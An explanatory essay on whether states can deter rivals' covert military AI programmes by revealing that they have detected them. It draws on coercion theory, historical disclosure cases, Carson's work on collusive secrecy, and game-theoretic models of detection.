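# Deterring covert military AI programmes by revealing that they have been detected

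## What it means to signal knowledge of a covert programme

A covert programme is the development of a weapon or military capability whose existence, purpose or scale a state hides from its rivals. In 1962, for example, the Soviet Union secretly moved nuclear missiles to Cuba. Armed groups run such programmes too. According to Israel, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah set up hidden sites in Beirut to turn ordinary rockets into guided missiles. States spend a great deal on uncovering their rivals' programmes. A state that finds one can keep watching quietly, tell the rival privately, or tell the world. It may reveal what it knows in the hope that a rival that knows it is being watched will drop the programme, or at least never use the resulting weapon, but the rival may instead speed up, hide the programme better or retaliate.

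This old problem now also arises with military artificial intelligence. The term covers software, mostly trained on large amounts of data, that recognises targets, steers drones, breaks into computer networks or advises commanders. Such software leaves different traces from a missile base, and some of it leaves very few.

### Deterrence and compellence

The basic vocabulary comes from coercion theory, the study of how threats change what others do. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), an introduction for military readers, traces the modern form of the theory to the economist Thomas Schelling and his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Deterrence persuades someone not to start something, as in Biddle's example of a sign advertising a burglar alarm. Compellence makes someone do something or stop something already under way. In 1956, for example, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats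 to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations against Egypt. Both deterrence and compellence can rest on punishment, the threat that an action will bring harm, or on denial, the threat that it will fail. In either case the target decides how to respond, whereas a state that bombs the facility is using what Schelling called brute force.

A state can only discover a programme that already exists, so asking the rival to shut it down is compellence. Warning the rival not to test, deploy or use the weapon is deterrence. One speech can attempt both, but there are good reasons to expect it to work better as deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Schelling pointed out that a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely because the opponent must make the next move, while a compellent demand needs a deadline. "Do nothing" is also a clearer instruction than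 "do something", which leaves open how much the rival must do. Every threat also needs an assurance, because "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other side believes it will be safe if it stands still.

A demand to end a secret AI programme is awkward because it is unclear what would count as stopping, how the rival could prove that it had stopped, and why it should believe that the accusations would then cease. Biddle cites Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. That figure covers compellent threats in general, which are backed by military power, so it probably overstates what revelation alone can achieve.

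### Disclosure, display of reach and capability revelation

Disclosure means deliberately revealing, in public or in private, what one has learned about a rival's secret activity. The Israeli army did this in 2010 when it published an intelligence map of Hezbollah's positions in a village in southern Lebanon. In *Coercive Disclosure*, Riemer and Sobelman (2019) use the title phrase to mean publishing intelligence to pressure an adversary into changing its behaviour. Both are veterans of Israeli military intelligence, and they remark that the practice goes against everything their old service stood for.

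A display of reach shows that a state can get into, disrupt or destroy the programme, not just that it knows about it. In January 2018 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, stole thousands of documents on Iran's nuclear programme from an archive in Tehran, and Prime Minister Netanyahu presented them publicly a few months later. His presentation disclosed what the documents contained and also displayed reach, because it showed that Israel had been able to take them. The display of reach was perhaps more unsettling for Iran's government.

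In capability revelation, a state reveals one of its own secret capabilities to influence a rival. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union see that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use this case to illustrate a dilemma. A state gets no deterrence from a capability it conceals. The rival may not believe a mere claim to have the capability, but proof may reveal enough for the rival to build a countermeasure. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, examines similar choices in cases that include three American bombers and strike aircraft (the B-1, F-117 and B-2).

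The bind matters here because a state that discloses what it knows also reveals, in a small way, that it has some means of finding out. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications. Green and Long think it could accept the risk because the interception technique was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an overhaul of their procedures. By contrast, Washington kept its tracking of Soviet missile submarines secret. When a spy ring gave it away, the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Green and Long generalise the pattern in a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, arguing that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when someone could duplicate it anyway and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt.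 Neither condition holds for a government with one well-placed agent inside a rival's AI laboratory.

### Three messages and three channels

A state that reveals its knowledge of a rival's programme may mean "we know", "we can reach it" or "we will act". Each can be true without the next, since a government may have a satellite picture of a building but no access to the computers inside, or have access but no intention of using it. President Kennedy combined "we know" with "we will act" in his television address of October 1962, when he set out the evidence of missiles in Cuba to reinforce an ultimatum. Most disclosures are less explicit. Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a study for NATO's centre on the subject, writes that a state can signal both its awareness and its readiness to respond by revealing an adversary's plans or capabilities. Disclosure conveys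 awareness fairly reliably, but the rival has to infer the readiness.

What the target infers from a disclosure depends on who makes it. Riemer and Sobelman argue that a disclosure needs no stated threat, because publication is itself an implied "informational threat", and that the target could read a disclosure from a state with a record of striking first as notice of an attack. So when Israel reveals that it knows about a site, Hezbollah may conclude that Israel will attack it. In 2011 Israeli officials gave the *Washington Post* a map of 950 Hezbollah installations, many of which the air force would have hit had war broken out that day. A state that knows where a fixed military site is located is close to being able to bomb it. Knowing about software gives a state much less ability to attack it. A data centre has an address, but a trained model that its owner has copied to several places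 has no single one, so a state could know a good deal about the model and still be unable to destroy it.

A government can make a public statement, approach the rival privately, or let the information out through a leak or an open-source publication (one based on material that anybody can obtain). Riemer and Sobelman favour the public route because, they say, a target can easily defy a private message, whereas publication engages several audiences at once and is hard to dismiss. Schelling's reasoning, however, suggests an advantage to the private approach. He compared coercive leverage to holding a hostage, who is worth something only while alive. Similarly, a government that has privately shown a rival what it knows can still threaten to publish it, but loses that threat once the information is public.

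Leaks fall somewhere in between. Governments have long authorised them, as Nilsson notes, and a leak spares the government from having to vouch for the story. Findings by private analysts who work from satellite images, patents or published papers can also support an official claim without endangering the agency's own sources and methods. But a rival that reads about its programme in a think-tank paper may not know whether any government is behind the paper. If none is, the paper has made the facts public without conveying a message from a government.

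### What a covert military AI programme could be

The phrase could describe at least four rather different things, and a state can hide each of them to a different degree.

One kind of covert programme is a hidden training cluster, a large group of specialised chips on which a state trains a powerful model for military use. Such a cluster needs buildings, electricity and cooling, so its existence is hard to conceal for long. Its purpose is easier to hide, since the same chips can train a commercial chatbot.

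Another kind of covert programme secretly adapts a commercial model for military use. Somebody else has already done the expensive training, so engineers can start from the finished model, or its outputs, and fit it to a military task using far fewer machines than the original training required. The work may not be visible from outside, and any evidence of it will be in documents and what people know.

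An autonomous weapon can find and attack targets without a person choosing each of them. Others can photograph an undeclared weapon of this kind, but its autonomy is in the software. A state could openly display the vehicle and disclose how many it has built, while keeping secret only how it behaves when nobody is steering it.

The offensive cyber agent, an AI system that finds and exploits weaknesses in a rival's networks with little human direction, is probably the easiest to hide. It needs no test range, and victims may notice it only after it has been used, or never. Green and Long observe that such capabilities may stop working once the opponent understands them, because the opponent repairs the weakness. A state that published the specific flaws a rival's agent relied on would therefore make the agent less effective even if the rival was not deterred. An agent good enough to find new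 flaws would be little affected, though.

States publicise much of their military AI work. In August 2026 the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* announced that Britain would gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a store of battlefield sensor data for training military models. A month later the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* invited proposals for models that let swarms keep working when communications degrade. It offered up to 12 companies access to data from more than 6 million object detections and quoted the Defence Secretary on "deterring our enemies". Both announcements are ordinary examples of capability revelation. By contrast, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a campaign group's investigation focused on Britain, concludes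 that intelligence agencies use advanced data processing almost entirely in secret.

A single project is therefore often partly open and partly covert. In February 2025 the Chinese state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour, and Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements. But HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian account of a Reuters analysis from October 2025, reports that the workings of China's new weapons and the extent of their use are state secrets. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) also found the extent of Chinese military AI unclear, despite the drones and robot dogs on display.

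### What open sources gave away in July 2026

The best recent example of exposure without spying is an article published by the news agency Reuters on 31 July 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). It describes a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen further military-linked cases.

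The subject was distillation, in which developers train a smaller, specialised model on the outputs of a powerful one so that it can run on modest hardware. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, which carries the Reuters report at length, describes three examples. Researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. The army's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on drones, where it could support navigation and targeting decisions even when communications were cut. At the Academy of Military Sciences, researchers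 ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

These published sources reveal a lot, including a unit, a foreign model and a workaround, and the Unit 96941 paper is close to a textbook case of a military adapting a commercial model. But a paper does not prove that a programme exists. The maritime work was a simulation, GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the unit's paper appeared in 2025, and distilled models gain only some of the abilities of the models they are trained to imitate. In an October 2025 analysis of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, Reuters also could not establish whether all the products had been built. The sample is also skewed, because these researchers published their work, so presumably nobody had ordered them to keep it secret. Whatever China most wants to hide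 is unlikely to be included.

The review barely counts as a signal from one state to another. Journalists and a think-tank produced it, and the White House, the Pentagon, China's foreign ministry and the People's Liberation Army did not respond to requests for comment. There is no evidence yet that any Chinese institution changed its work as a result of the review.

### No direct case so far

As of early October 2026, no state is known to have publicly exposed a specific covert military AI programme in order to deter it. A news search going back to August 2026 found only open announcements, such as the British ones. The search could have missed cases, and a private warning between governments would leave no public trace.

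Two American accusations come closest to signalling knowledge of a covert programme. The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research* mentions a State Department warning that the Chinese company DeepSeek helps support China's military and intelligence operations. The warning is an official statement about military AI, but it concerns a well-known company's support and reveals no hidden programme. In July 2026 the Trump administration alleged that another Chinese company, Moonshot, had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which Moonshot denied. That dispute is about the unauthorised extraction of American technology, and nobody presented Kimi K3 as a secret weapon.

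Most of the evidence on whether exposure deters has to be indirect. It includes theoretical models of how a rival should act when it might be caught, histories of governments exposing other weapons programmes, the American and British release of intelligence on Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and experiments and war games. Technical estimates of what a rival could detect are closer to the subject, as are proposals for AI such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

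Most of this is analogy, and the analogies are imperfect. A missile site is fixed and easy to recognise, while a model can be moved overnight and the chips that trained it have many innocent uses. The public historical record is also skewed towards failures. Nilsson points out that when deterrence succeeds, usually nothing happens, and outsiders rarely see how the adversary reached its decision.

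## How disclosure could deter, and how it could backfire

Revealing that a rival's covert programme has been detected leaves its engineers, machines and money in place. Disclosure can therefore deter only by changing what the rival expects to happen next, or by making trouble for people who had counted on secrecy. Either effect can backfire on the state that made the disclosure.

### The threat that comes with publication

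Riemer and Sobelman count intelligence, like armies and economic power, as a tool of coercion. They see an "informational threat" in publication, which makes the rival guess what the discloser means to do and how much else it has seen. If those guesses are alarming enough, the rival stops. A government can also release its material in instalments, exposing another secret for each month that the rival refuses to stop. This keeps some of the leverage that a coercer would lose by using everything at once, as in Schelling's picture of the hostage.

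The argument is strongest for clandestine groups, which need secrecy to survive. Riemer and Sobelman think that steady exposure can make such a group feel vulnerable and even break the trust between its members. A government laboratory can survive without secrecy because the state will keep paying its staff, though its director may lose some weeks looking for the leaker.

Whether disclosure deters a state therefore depends on the consequences the state expects if it is caught. An air strike would be one such consequence, if the discloser could carry it out and the rival believed that it would. Without the prospect of something like this, the threat of disclosure is weak. Riemer and Sobelman concede that disclosure is often insufficient by itself and works better alongside credible threats and military force. In a longer 2023 article, they add that it can fail, or succeed only partially, against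 an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and international pressure. A large power that regards military AI as vital to its security is probably determined and able to withstand such pressure.

The newest test of the concept is also discouraging. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, examine Israel's campaign in the early 1960s against the German scientists involved in Egypt's missile programme. They conclude that such campaigns may achieve less than intended, have unplanned effects, or harm the disclosing state politically and diplomatically. One case is not enough to estimate how likely these outcomes are, but Riemer is one of the two people who named the concept, so the conclusion does not come from an opponent of it.

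### Outside pressure, lost time and a reputation for reach

Disclosure can also work by giving allies, suppliers and neighbours a reason to act and some evidence to justify acting. They may then impose penalties that the discloser could not impose alone. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a 2018 article on nuclear proliferation by Carnegie and Carson, says that most scholars of international rules have taken this view of publicity. In the usual account, exposing a violator lets other states coordinate their punishment, and it reassures the states that comply, because they can expect to hear about it if anyone cheats.

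A state can choose how much of its evidence to show each audience. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, Turkey ran a disclosure campaign that Riemer and Sobelman read as coercion aimed at both Saudi Arabia and the United States. That November, President Erdoğan publicly confirmed that recordings related to the killing existed, without releasing them, and said that Saudi, American, German, French and British officials had already listened to them.

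But disclosure can mobilise outsiders without deterring the target. In 1917 President Wilson gave the American press the Zimmermann telegram, a message decrypted by British intelligence in which Germany sounded out Mexico about an alliance against the United States. The disclosure roused the American public and helped bring the United States into the First World War, but it did not make Germany back down.

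Outsiders have less leverage over military AI programmes than over nuclear ones. No treaty like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them, and the large powers all run some of them openly. A foreign ministry that learns of a secret programme may well do nothing. The exception is a programme that depends on outside suppliers for chips, models or computing services, because those suppliers can cut it off.

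Exposure can also delay a programme whether or not it changes the owner's mind, which is closer to sabotage than to deterrence. Once a site's location is public, its owner has to assume that the site is a target, clear it out and start again elsewhere. An Israeli intelligence official told Riemer and Sobelman that Hezbollah did this within days when Israel exposed its missile sites in Beirut, though the project carried on. The delay to an AI programme would depend on what had to be moved. A team that only had to move a model's files would lose almost no time. Nobody can move a large data centre in a week, so its owner would more likely stay put, add air defences and take the risk.

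Finally, disclosure might deter by making the rival wonder how many of its other secrets the discloser knows. Lewis (1989) made a similar argument about weapons in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a note that the RAND Corporation prepared for the US Air Force. He thought that enemy planners who have been surprised a few times may begin to worry about what they have still not detected, and that their leaders may come to distrust the estimates they receive and so be a little slower to gamble on an attack.

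This worry could be greater for an AI programme than for a missile site. A developer who learns that a foreign intelligence service has been inside the laboratory cannot easily be sure that it only observed. Someone may have altered the training data or the code, and a commander may hesitate to rely on a weapon that might have been tampered with. This fear helps the discloser only if it leads to caution. A government that thinks its rival is about to sabotage the programme could instead decide to finish it sooner.

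### What the discloser gives up

These possible gains come with a fairly certain loss, because a state that publishes what it knows gives the rival reason to look for the breach. If the source is a person, that person may die. Intelligence officers call the choice between using intelligence and protecting its source the Coventry dilemma, after a story that Churchill left the city of Coventry undefended against a German air raid to avoid revealing that Britain had broken the Enigma cipher. Later historians rejected the story, but states do face the choice it describes. Riemer and Sobelman point out that the benefit of disclosure comes immediately, while the loss is felt in a war, when the discloser may need the source most.

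By Riemer and Sobelman's count, Israel had publicly revealed highly sensitive intelligence for strategic purposes only twice before the recent wave of disclosures, and intelligence officials fiercely resisted both times. In June 1967 army radio broadcast a telephone call in which the leaders of Egypt and Jordan agreed to accuse the West of taking part in Israel's attack. In October 1985 the head of military intelligence played a recording on television that tied the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* to the Palestine Liberation Organization. *First an Inch* (2022), from the Israeli security institute INSS, describes a country with a "culture of secrecy" whose intelligence services now appear in the media more than ever, and accepts that disclosure often has strategic value.

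A disclosure can ruin more sources than the one it reveals, because the rival also learns what its enemies look for. If a government announces that it found a hidden computing cluster by spotting its cooling plant, the owner will disguise the cooling at every other site, including sites the government has not yet found.

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, summarized the Pentagon's policy on its own secret weapons as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." That leaves open which weapons are worth revealing and which should stay secret. Green and Long would decide using their two tests, how unique the capability is and how easily the rival could respond.

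A clear example of a capability worth hiding is CANOPY WING, an American electronic-warfare programme of the early 1980s that is known from East German intelligence sources. It was meant to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret because it was hard to replace and the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. Revealing the alleged American techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch would carry the same risk.

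Most earlier scholars thought that states seldom gain by revealing secret military capabilities. Green and Long accept this for crises and wars but argue that a long peacetime competition is different. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that it might be different because states in peacetime compete over what allies, enemies and their own citizens think of them, and a reputation for strength may be worth more than a surprise saved for a war that never comes. He also recommends the compromise the United States adopted with stealth aircraft, which was to show what they could do but hide how they worked.

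### The submarine evidence, and the danger of imitators

Green and Long base their case on the Cold War contest over ballistic-missile submarines, which were meant to survive a first strike and retaliate. The United States did not reveal how it tracked Soviet submarines, but it was more open about its intentions. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986), a review by an American naval research centre, concluded that a reasonable analyst reading official statements would infer that Soviet missile submarines were and would remain targets. According to the Naval Submarine League, the tracking advantage eroded from the mid-1970s, after John Walker's spy ring told Moscow how easily its submarines could be heard.

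Holmes writes that the Soviet navy pulled its submarines back into "bastions" near home, where shore-based aircraft and the surface fleet could protect them, even though its missiles had gained range and the submarines could have roamed more widely. He attributes this partly to better Western anti-submarine methods and partly to an old Soviet preference for defence.

Green and Long say that the history confirms their predictions about when a state will signal and when it will conceal. Those predictions concern American choices, so the finding is weaker evidence on whether signalling worked. The Soviet use of bastions has several possible causes, including longer-range missiles, since a submarine that can hit its target from home waters has little reason to leave. The CNA review also says that Soviet planners probably expected the Americans to hunt their submarines, because they would have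 done the same. If so, they learned rather little from the official statements. The Soviet Union also kept the submarines and changed where they sailed, much as Hezbollah changed its locations.

Revealing a capability may have a further drawback that Green and Long's two tests leave out, because they consider only the rival and the discloser, and not others who are watching. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange in *International Security* between David Allison and Stephen Herzog on one side and Green and Long on the other, discusses the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a military technology to others. A state that demonstrates a capability shows that it is possible, which is often the hardest fact for an imitator to establish. Green and Long's original conditions limit this danger somewhat. If they are right that states mostly reveal capabilities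 others could duplicate anyway, much of the diffusion would happen without disclosure. But a demonstration may still lead a state that could duplicate a capability to decide to try.

The same worry is stronger when a government discloses a rival's AI weapon. If it published evidence that a rival's drones can pick out and attack targets without a human operator, every other defence ministry would learn, without running its own field trials, that such drones work.

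### Two American schemes for revealing weapons

Lewis's RAND note grew out of a 1982 request from the Air Force's director of plans, who asked whether revealing a secret weapon could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. The reasoning was sound, because the better the United States hid its best equipment, the more the Kremlin might overrate its own chances. Lewis defined "deliberate capability revelation" as the intentional release of authentic information about previously covert capabilities in order to change an adversary's view of the military balance. The definition covers hardware rather than plans or intentions, and excludes releases meant mainly to deceive.

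Lewis largely opposed revealing a secret capability during a crisis. To stop a slide to war, he argued, the capability would have to be unlike anything the enemy had foreseen and startling enough to shake its leaders. It would also need to have a predictable effect and be so well protected that the enemy had not already learned of it and prepared a counter. Lewis could think of only one weapon in modern history that came close, the atomic bomb, and he noted that even then Stalin pretended to be unimpressed.

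If such a weapon existed, junior experts would recognise its technical importance, but the message would weaken or become distorted on its way up to the people who decide about war. Those people have usually come close to war for political reasons that a new weapon does not change. Even if they drew back, they would keep competing and start work on a countermeasure. A demonstration could also succeed too well. Lewis imagined the United States dropping sonar buoys directly over every deployed Soviet missile submarine at once, to show that it could find them all. He thought the adverse reactions might well outweigh the gains.

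Lewis's more modest peacetime scheme aims only to make the enemy's routine estimates less certain. Even this requires channels the enemy trusts, detailed knowledge of how it makes those estimates, and a good picture of what it already knows. A state that does this too often will look like a habitual schemer. Lewis recommended using the scheme occasionally, when a good opportunity arises.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen is more hopeful about crises than Lewis. Jensen draws on formal models and historical cases to identify situations in which revealing a secret capability may be useful, whether to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. The two disagree less than it seems, because Lewis asks whether a revelation can halt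 a crisis by itself, whereas a leader who would otherwise order a strike may reasonably settle for much less.

Mahnken, writing for an American defence think-tank in 2020, borrows a good deal from this debate, but his "selective disclosure" has a different goal, which is to provoke a response from the enemy. He distinguishes standard programmes, which are public from the start, from classified ones, which a state conceals to delay the enemy's response. Before revealing something, he argues, a state should consider how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it can find a counter and with how much effort, and how soon the revealing state can make its own next move. A state might display an advanced system to frighten the enemy, or show off a technological dead end so that the enemy wastes money pursuing it. It might also hint at a capability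 that does not exist, which Lewis's definition rules out. In a shorter version for War on the Rocks, Mahnken counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the successes of this approach against the Soviet Union.

So Lewis could count the same Soviet reaction as a failure and Mahnken could count it as a success. A revelation that leads an enemy to build an expensive air-defence network has not deterred it from anything, but the enemy has less to spend on attack. Anyone who wants to apply this to covert AI programmes should consider carefully which reaction they would provoke. A rival might respond to exposure by burying its data centres under mountains, which would waste some of its money, but it might instead spend money on doubling the size of the programme. Mahnken leaves for further work the question of which behaviours a state should hope to induce and which it should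 avoid inducing.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

During the Korean War the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly combat missions and man anti-aircraft defences. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953 and, according to Soviet records, shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence noticed quickly, and the US government could have embarrassed Moscow publicly. Instead, according to Lawfare, it kept the Soviet secret until a wave of declassification half a century later.

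In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on Korea, and his 2018 book *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that this silence came from both governments' wish to keep the war limited. Shulsky (2019), in a review for the US Naval War College also titled *Secret Wars*, sets out the two parts of the argument. A leader who does not publicise an enemy's covert intervention avoids stirring up citizens who would demand victory by any means, and so keeps room to settle. The silence also shows the enemy that its opponent wants limits, and the two sides end up bargaining without either admitting that there is an issue to settle.

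A serious objection to public disclosure is that it makes it harder for the rival to back down. A government can drop a secret programme without losing face, because officially the programme never existed. Once a foreign president has denounced it on television, stopping looks like surrender. The accusing government also comes under pressure, since its voters will ask what it intends to do about the threat. Warning the rival privately avoids both problems.

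Carson studied covert interventions in the wars in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), the reviewer John Schuessler reports that Carson's theory is right about both outcome and process in 12 of 16 interventions. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, warns that governments hide or destroy records of such operations and that the surviving evidence may be thinnest for authoritarian states. A simpler possible explanation for Washington's silence about the Soviet pilots is that it wanted to protect the sources that had found them, although Carson argues that operational security alone has trouble explaining why enemies collude.

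Schuessler questions a more basic assumption of Carson's theory, that every great power wants to avoid a large war and thinks one likely enough to work at preventing it. If everyone is so afraid, he asks, why do hawks have any influence? He suspects that the stakes matter more than Carson allows, and that states fight some wars in secret because they can accept losing them. If he is right, Carson's argument applies poorly to AI. Governments that think the leading AI power will dominate the century would not accept losing, and they may see little reason to spare a rival embarrassment.

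Secrecy also suggests different intentions in a weapons programme than in a military intervention. When Soviet pilots flew in Chinese markings during the Korean War, an American analyst could read the disguise as restraint, because open Soviet entry into the war would have been worse. Hiding an AI programme doesn't make it more restrained, so an analyst who discovers one is more likely to conclude that its owner plans to surprise somebody.

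The point about room to retreat does carry over, and Riemer and Sobelman directly disagree with Carson about it. They prefer publicity because a target can ignore a private message. But the main target they study was an armed group inside a weak state, exposed to bombing and dependent on outside patrons. Carson's cases involve great powers facing each other with nuclear weapons or the prospect of a general war, which is closer to the situation of the United States and China. Between such rivals, it seems wiser to start in private and keep publication in reserve.

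### What publicity tells everyone else

Carnegie and Carson are concerned with how disclosure affects other states. They start from a finding in sociology and economics that people become more likely to drink or cheat on their taxes when they learn that many others do. Rules survive partly because people don't know how often others break them.

Carnegie and Carson describe two ways that revealing violations could lead other states to commit their own. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that violations are common and concludes that its own would bring less disgrace. This mechanism operates even if the violator is on the other side of the world. In the threat mechanism, which is more direct, a government that learns its neighbour is building a bomb may want one for protection.

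To work out when a state would therefore keep quiet about a violation, they imagine three states. The first may secretly break a rule. The second, the enforcer, detects the violation and wants the rule to survive. The third, the onlooker, learns of the violation only if the enforcer publishes its evidence. The enforcer publishes if publicity would bring the violator back into compliance, which would reassure the onlooker. It also publishes if the onlooker would comply regardless. It hides the violation only when it cannot reverse the violation and expects that the onlooker, on learning of it, would break the rule too.

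They then compared this with declassified American documents on secret nuclear programmes after 1967. For each country, they recorded how likely US officials thought exposure was to make it comply, and how many other states the officials expected to seek weapons in response. American leaders obscured what they knew when they believed that a programme was irreversible and would set off others. Otherwise they shared the information, to reassure friends and organise punishment. This is good evidence about why officials kept quiet. It is harder to establish whether their silence prevented any bombs, because the evidence for that is what those same officials expected to happen if they spoke.

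Keeping detected violations secret also carries risks. The truth may come out later and embarrass the enforcer. Once other states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. They begin to suspect unannounced programmes, and some may arm on that suspicion. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation with less freedom to choose what it reports might ease this problem.

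In their model, a hidden violation goes unpunished. A government that understands this has a strong reason to rush its programme past the point where anyone could reverse it, because the enforcer will then be inclined to keep the violation secret. Staying silent may therefore protect the rule but also reward the governments that cheat fastest.

Carnegie and Carson's theory suggests that an enforcer that detects a covert military AI programme will often stay silent. They expect silence when the enforcer doubts that exposure can reverse a violation and when rivals and neighbours are likely to respond in kind. The enforcer will often have that doubt about a software programme, because its rollback is hard to prove, and rivals and neighbours are quite likely to respond in kind. This threat mechanism does not depend on existing law. The pessimism mechanism has less scope here because there is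 little settled law to lose faith in, though Carnegie and Carson note that norms may be most fragile when they are young, and any norm about autonomous weapons would be very young.

However, their assumption that the enforcer would rather see one violator than two fits military AI badly. A state that is building military AI itself may not mind a second violator if that violator is an ally. Such a state might go public mainly to frighten its allies into rearming.

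### From revealing a weapon to revealing knowledge

Green and Long, Lewis and Mahnken all wrote about a state revealing its own capabilities. A state that exposes a rival's programme reveals what it knows about the rival, and this difference matters in more than one way.

A state that reveals it has detected a covert programme risks losing the intelligence source it relied on. If the rival closes off that source, the discloser knows less about the rival, but its own forces are as strong as before. A stealth bomber, by contrast, is worth less once an enemy learns how to beat it. Green and Long's tests still apply fairly well to revealing a detection. The discloser should ask whether it could learn the same thing another way, and whether the rival can close off the source. Having several possible sources helps on both counts, because the discloser has alternatives and the rival will not know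 which source to close. Their example of the Korean airliner in 1983 has elements of both kinds of revelation, since the Reagan administration used its intercepts to expose a Soviet lie and gave away a listening capability in doing so.

Green and Long worry that a rival will dismiss a bare claim to have a secret weapon, as the general does in *Dr. Strangelove*, because it cannot check. But a rival can check a claim about its own programme, because it already knows whether the programme exists. A private message therefore needs very little evidence, only enough detail to rule out a lucky guess, such as a project name or the date of a failed test. The public and third parties cannot check, so they demand documents and photographs, and releasing those exposes the sources. This advantage of private disclosure does not arise in theories about displaying weapons.

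Bluffing, however, gets much harder. Mahnken can recommend hinting at weapons that may not exist because the enemy cannot be certain that they don't, but a rival knows where its own training clusters are. If a government accuses its rival of running a secret cluster in what is really an empty warehouse, the rival learns that its real cluster is safe and that the accuser is looking in the wrong place.

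Revealing that a programme has been detected also lacks the direct effect of the revelations Lewis had in mind, which were supposed to deter by changing the enemy's estimate of who would win a war. A rival's drones work just as well after it learns that the Americans know about them. Its estimate changes only if the discloser can use what it knows, by striking the site, building a defence or repairing the flaws that a cyber weapon exploits. Otherwise, the rival may be irritated by the exposure but continue the programme.

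Lewis feared that technical news would lose its force as it passed from junior experts to the leadership. News that a foreign power has penetrated a secret programme could also lose force on the way up, but for a different reason. It reaches the managers and security officers who were supposed to keep the programme secret, and they understand it at once but have a strong reason to play it down. A private warning from one intelligence service to another could be held back by the person it embarrasses most, so a state that wants to influence the rival's leader should address the leader directly.

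## Models of deterrence when detection is uncertain

Intelligence about a secret weapons programme is often wrong, and both sides know it. The watching state must decide how far to trust its evidence, while the state that may be building weapons must guess how much the watcher can see. Game theorists have studied this problem for nuclear weapons, often with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq in mind. None of the models below is about AI. In each, governments make the best choice they can, given what they expect the other side to do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

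### Spying on a possible bomb builder

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a game between two enemies. The builder wants a nuclear bomb and can make one. The watcher wants to prevent this and can destroy the bomb, or the facilities about to produce it, in a limited strike. The builder moves first and in secret. It can build, refrain, or refrain and open its facilities to prove that there is no bomb. If it opens them, the game ends peacefully. Otherwise, the watcher must decide whether to attack.

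The builder's best outcome is to have the bomb and escape attack, and its worst is to build the bomb and lose it to a strike. The watcher's best outcome is no bomb and no attack. Its second choice is to destroy a real bomb, its third is to strike a country that has none, and its last is to leave the builder with a bomb.

The watcher also does not know how much the builder would mind an inspection. Some builders would open their facilities if that were the only way to avoid an attack, but others would rather be attacked, because an inspection would humiliate them at home or make them look weak to their neighbours. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that Saddam Hussein objected this strongly to inspections because he feared that revealing Iraq's lack of weapons of mass destruction would encourage Iran and Israel to attack.

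Before deciding, the watcher gets a signal from its intelligence system, either "bomb" or "no bomb". The signal is right with probability α, which lies between one half and one. If α is 80 percent, the system misses a fifth of real bombs and raises a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where there is no bomb. Both the watcher and the builder know α.

In equilibrium, both the builder and the watcher randomise, with probabilities that depend on α. If the watcher never attacked, the builder would always build. If the watcher always attacked, the builder would never build, so the watcher would have no reason to attack.

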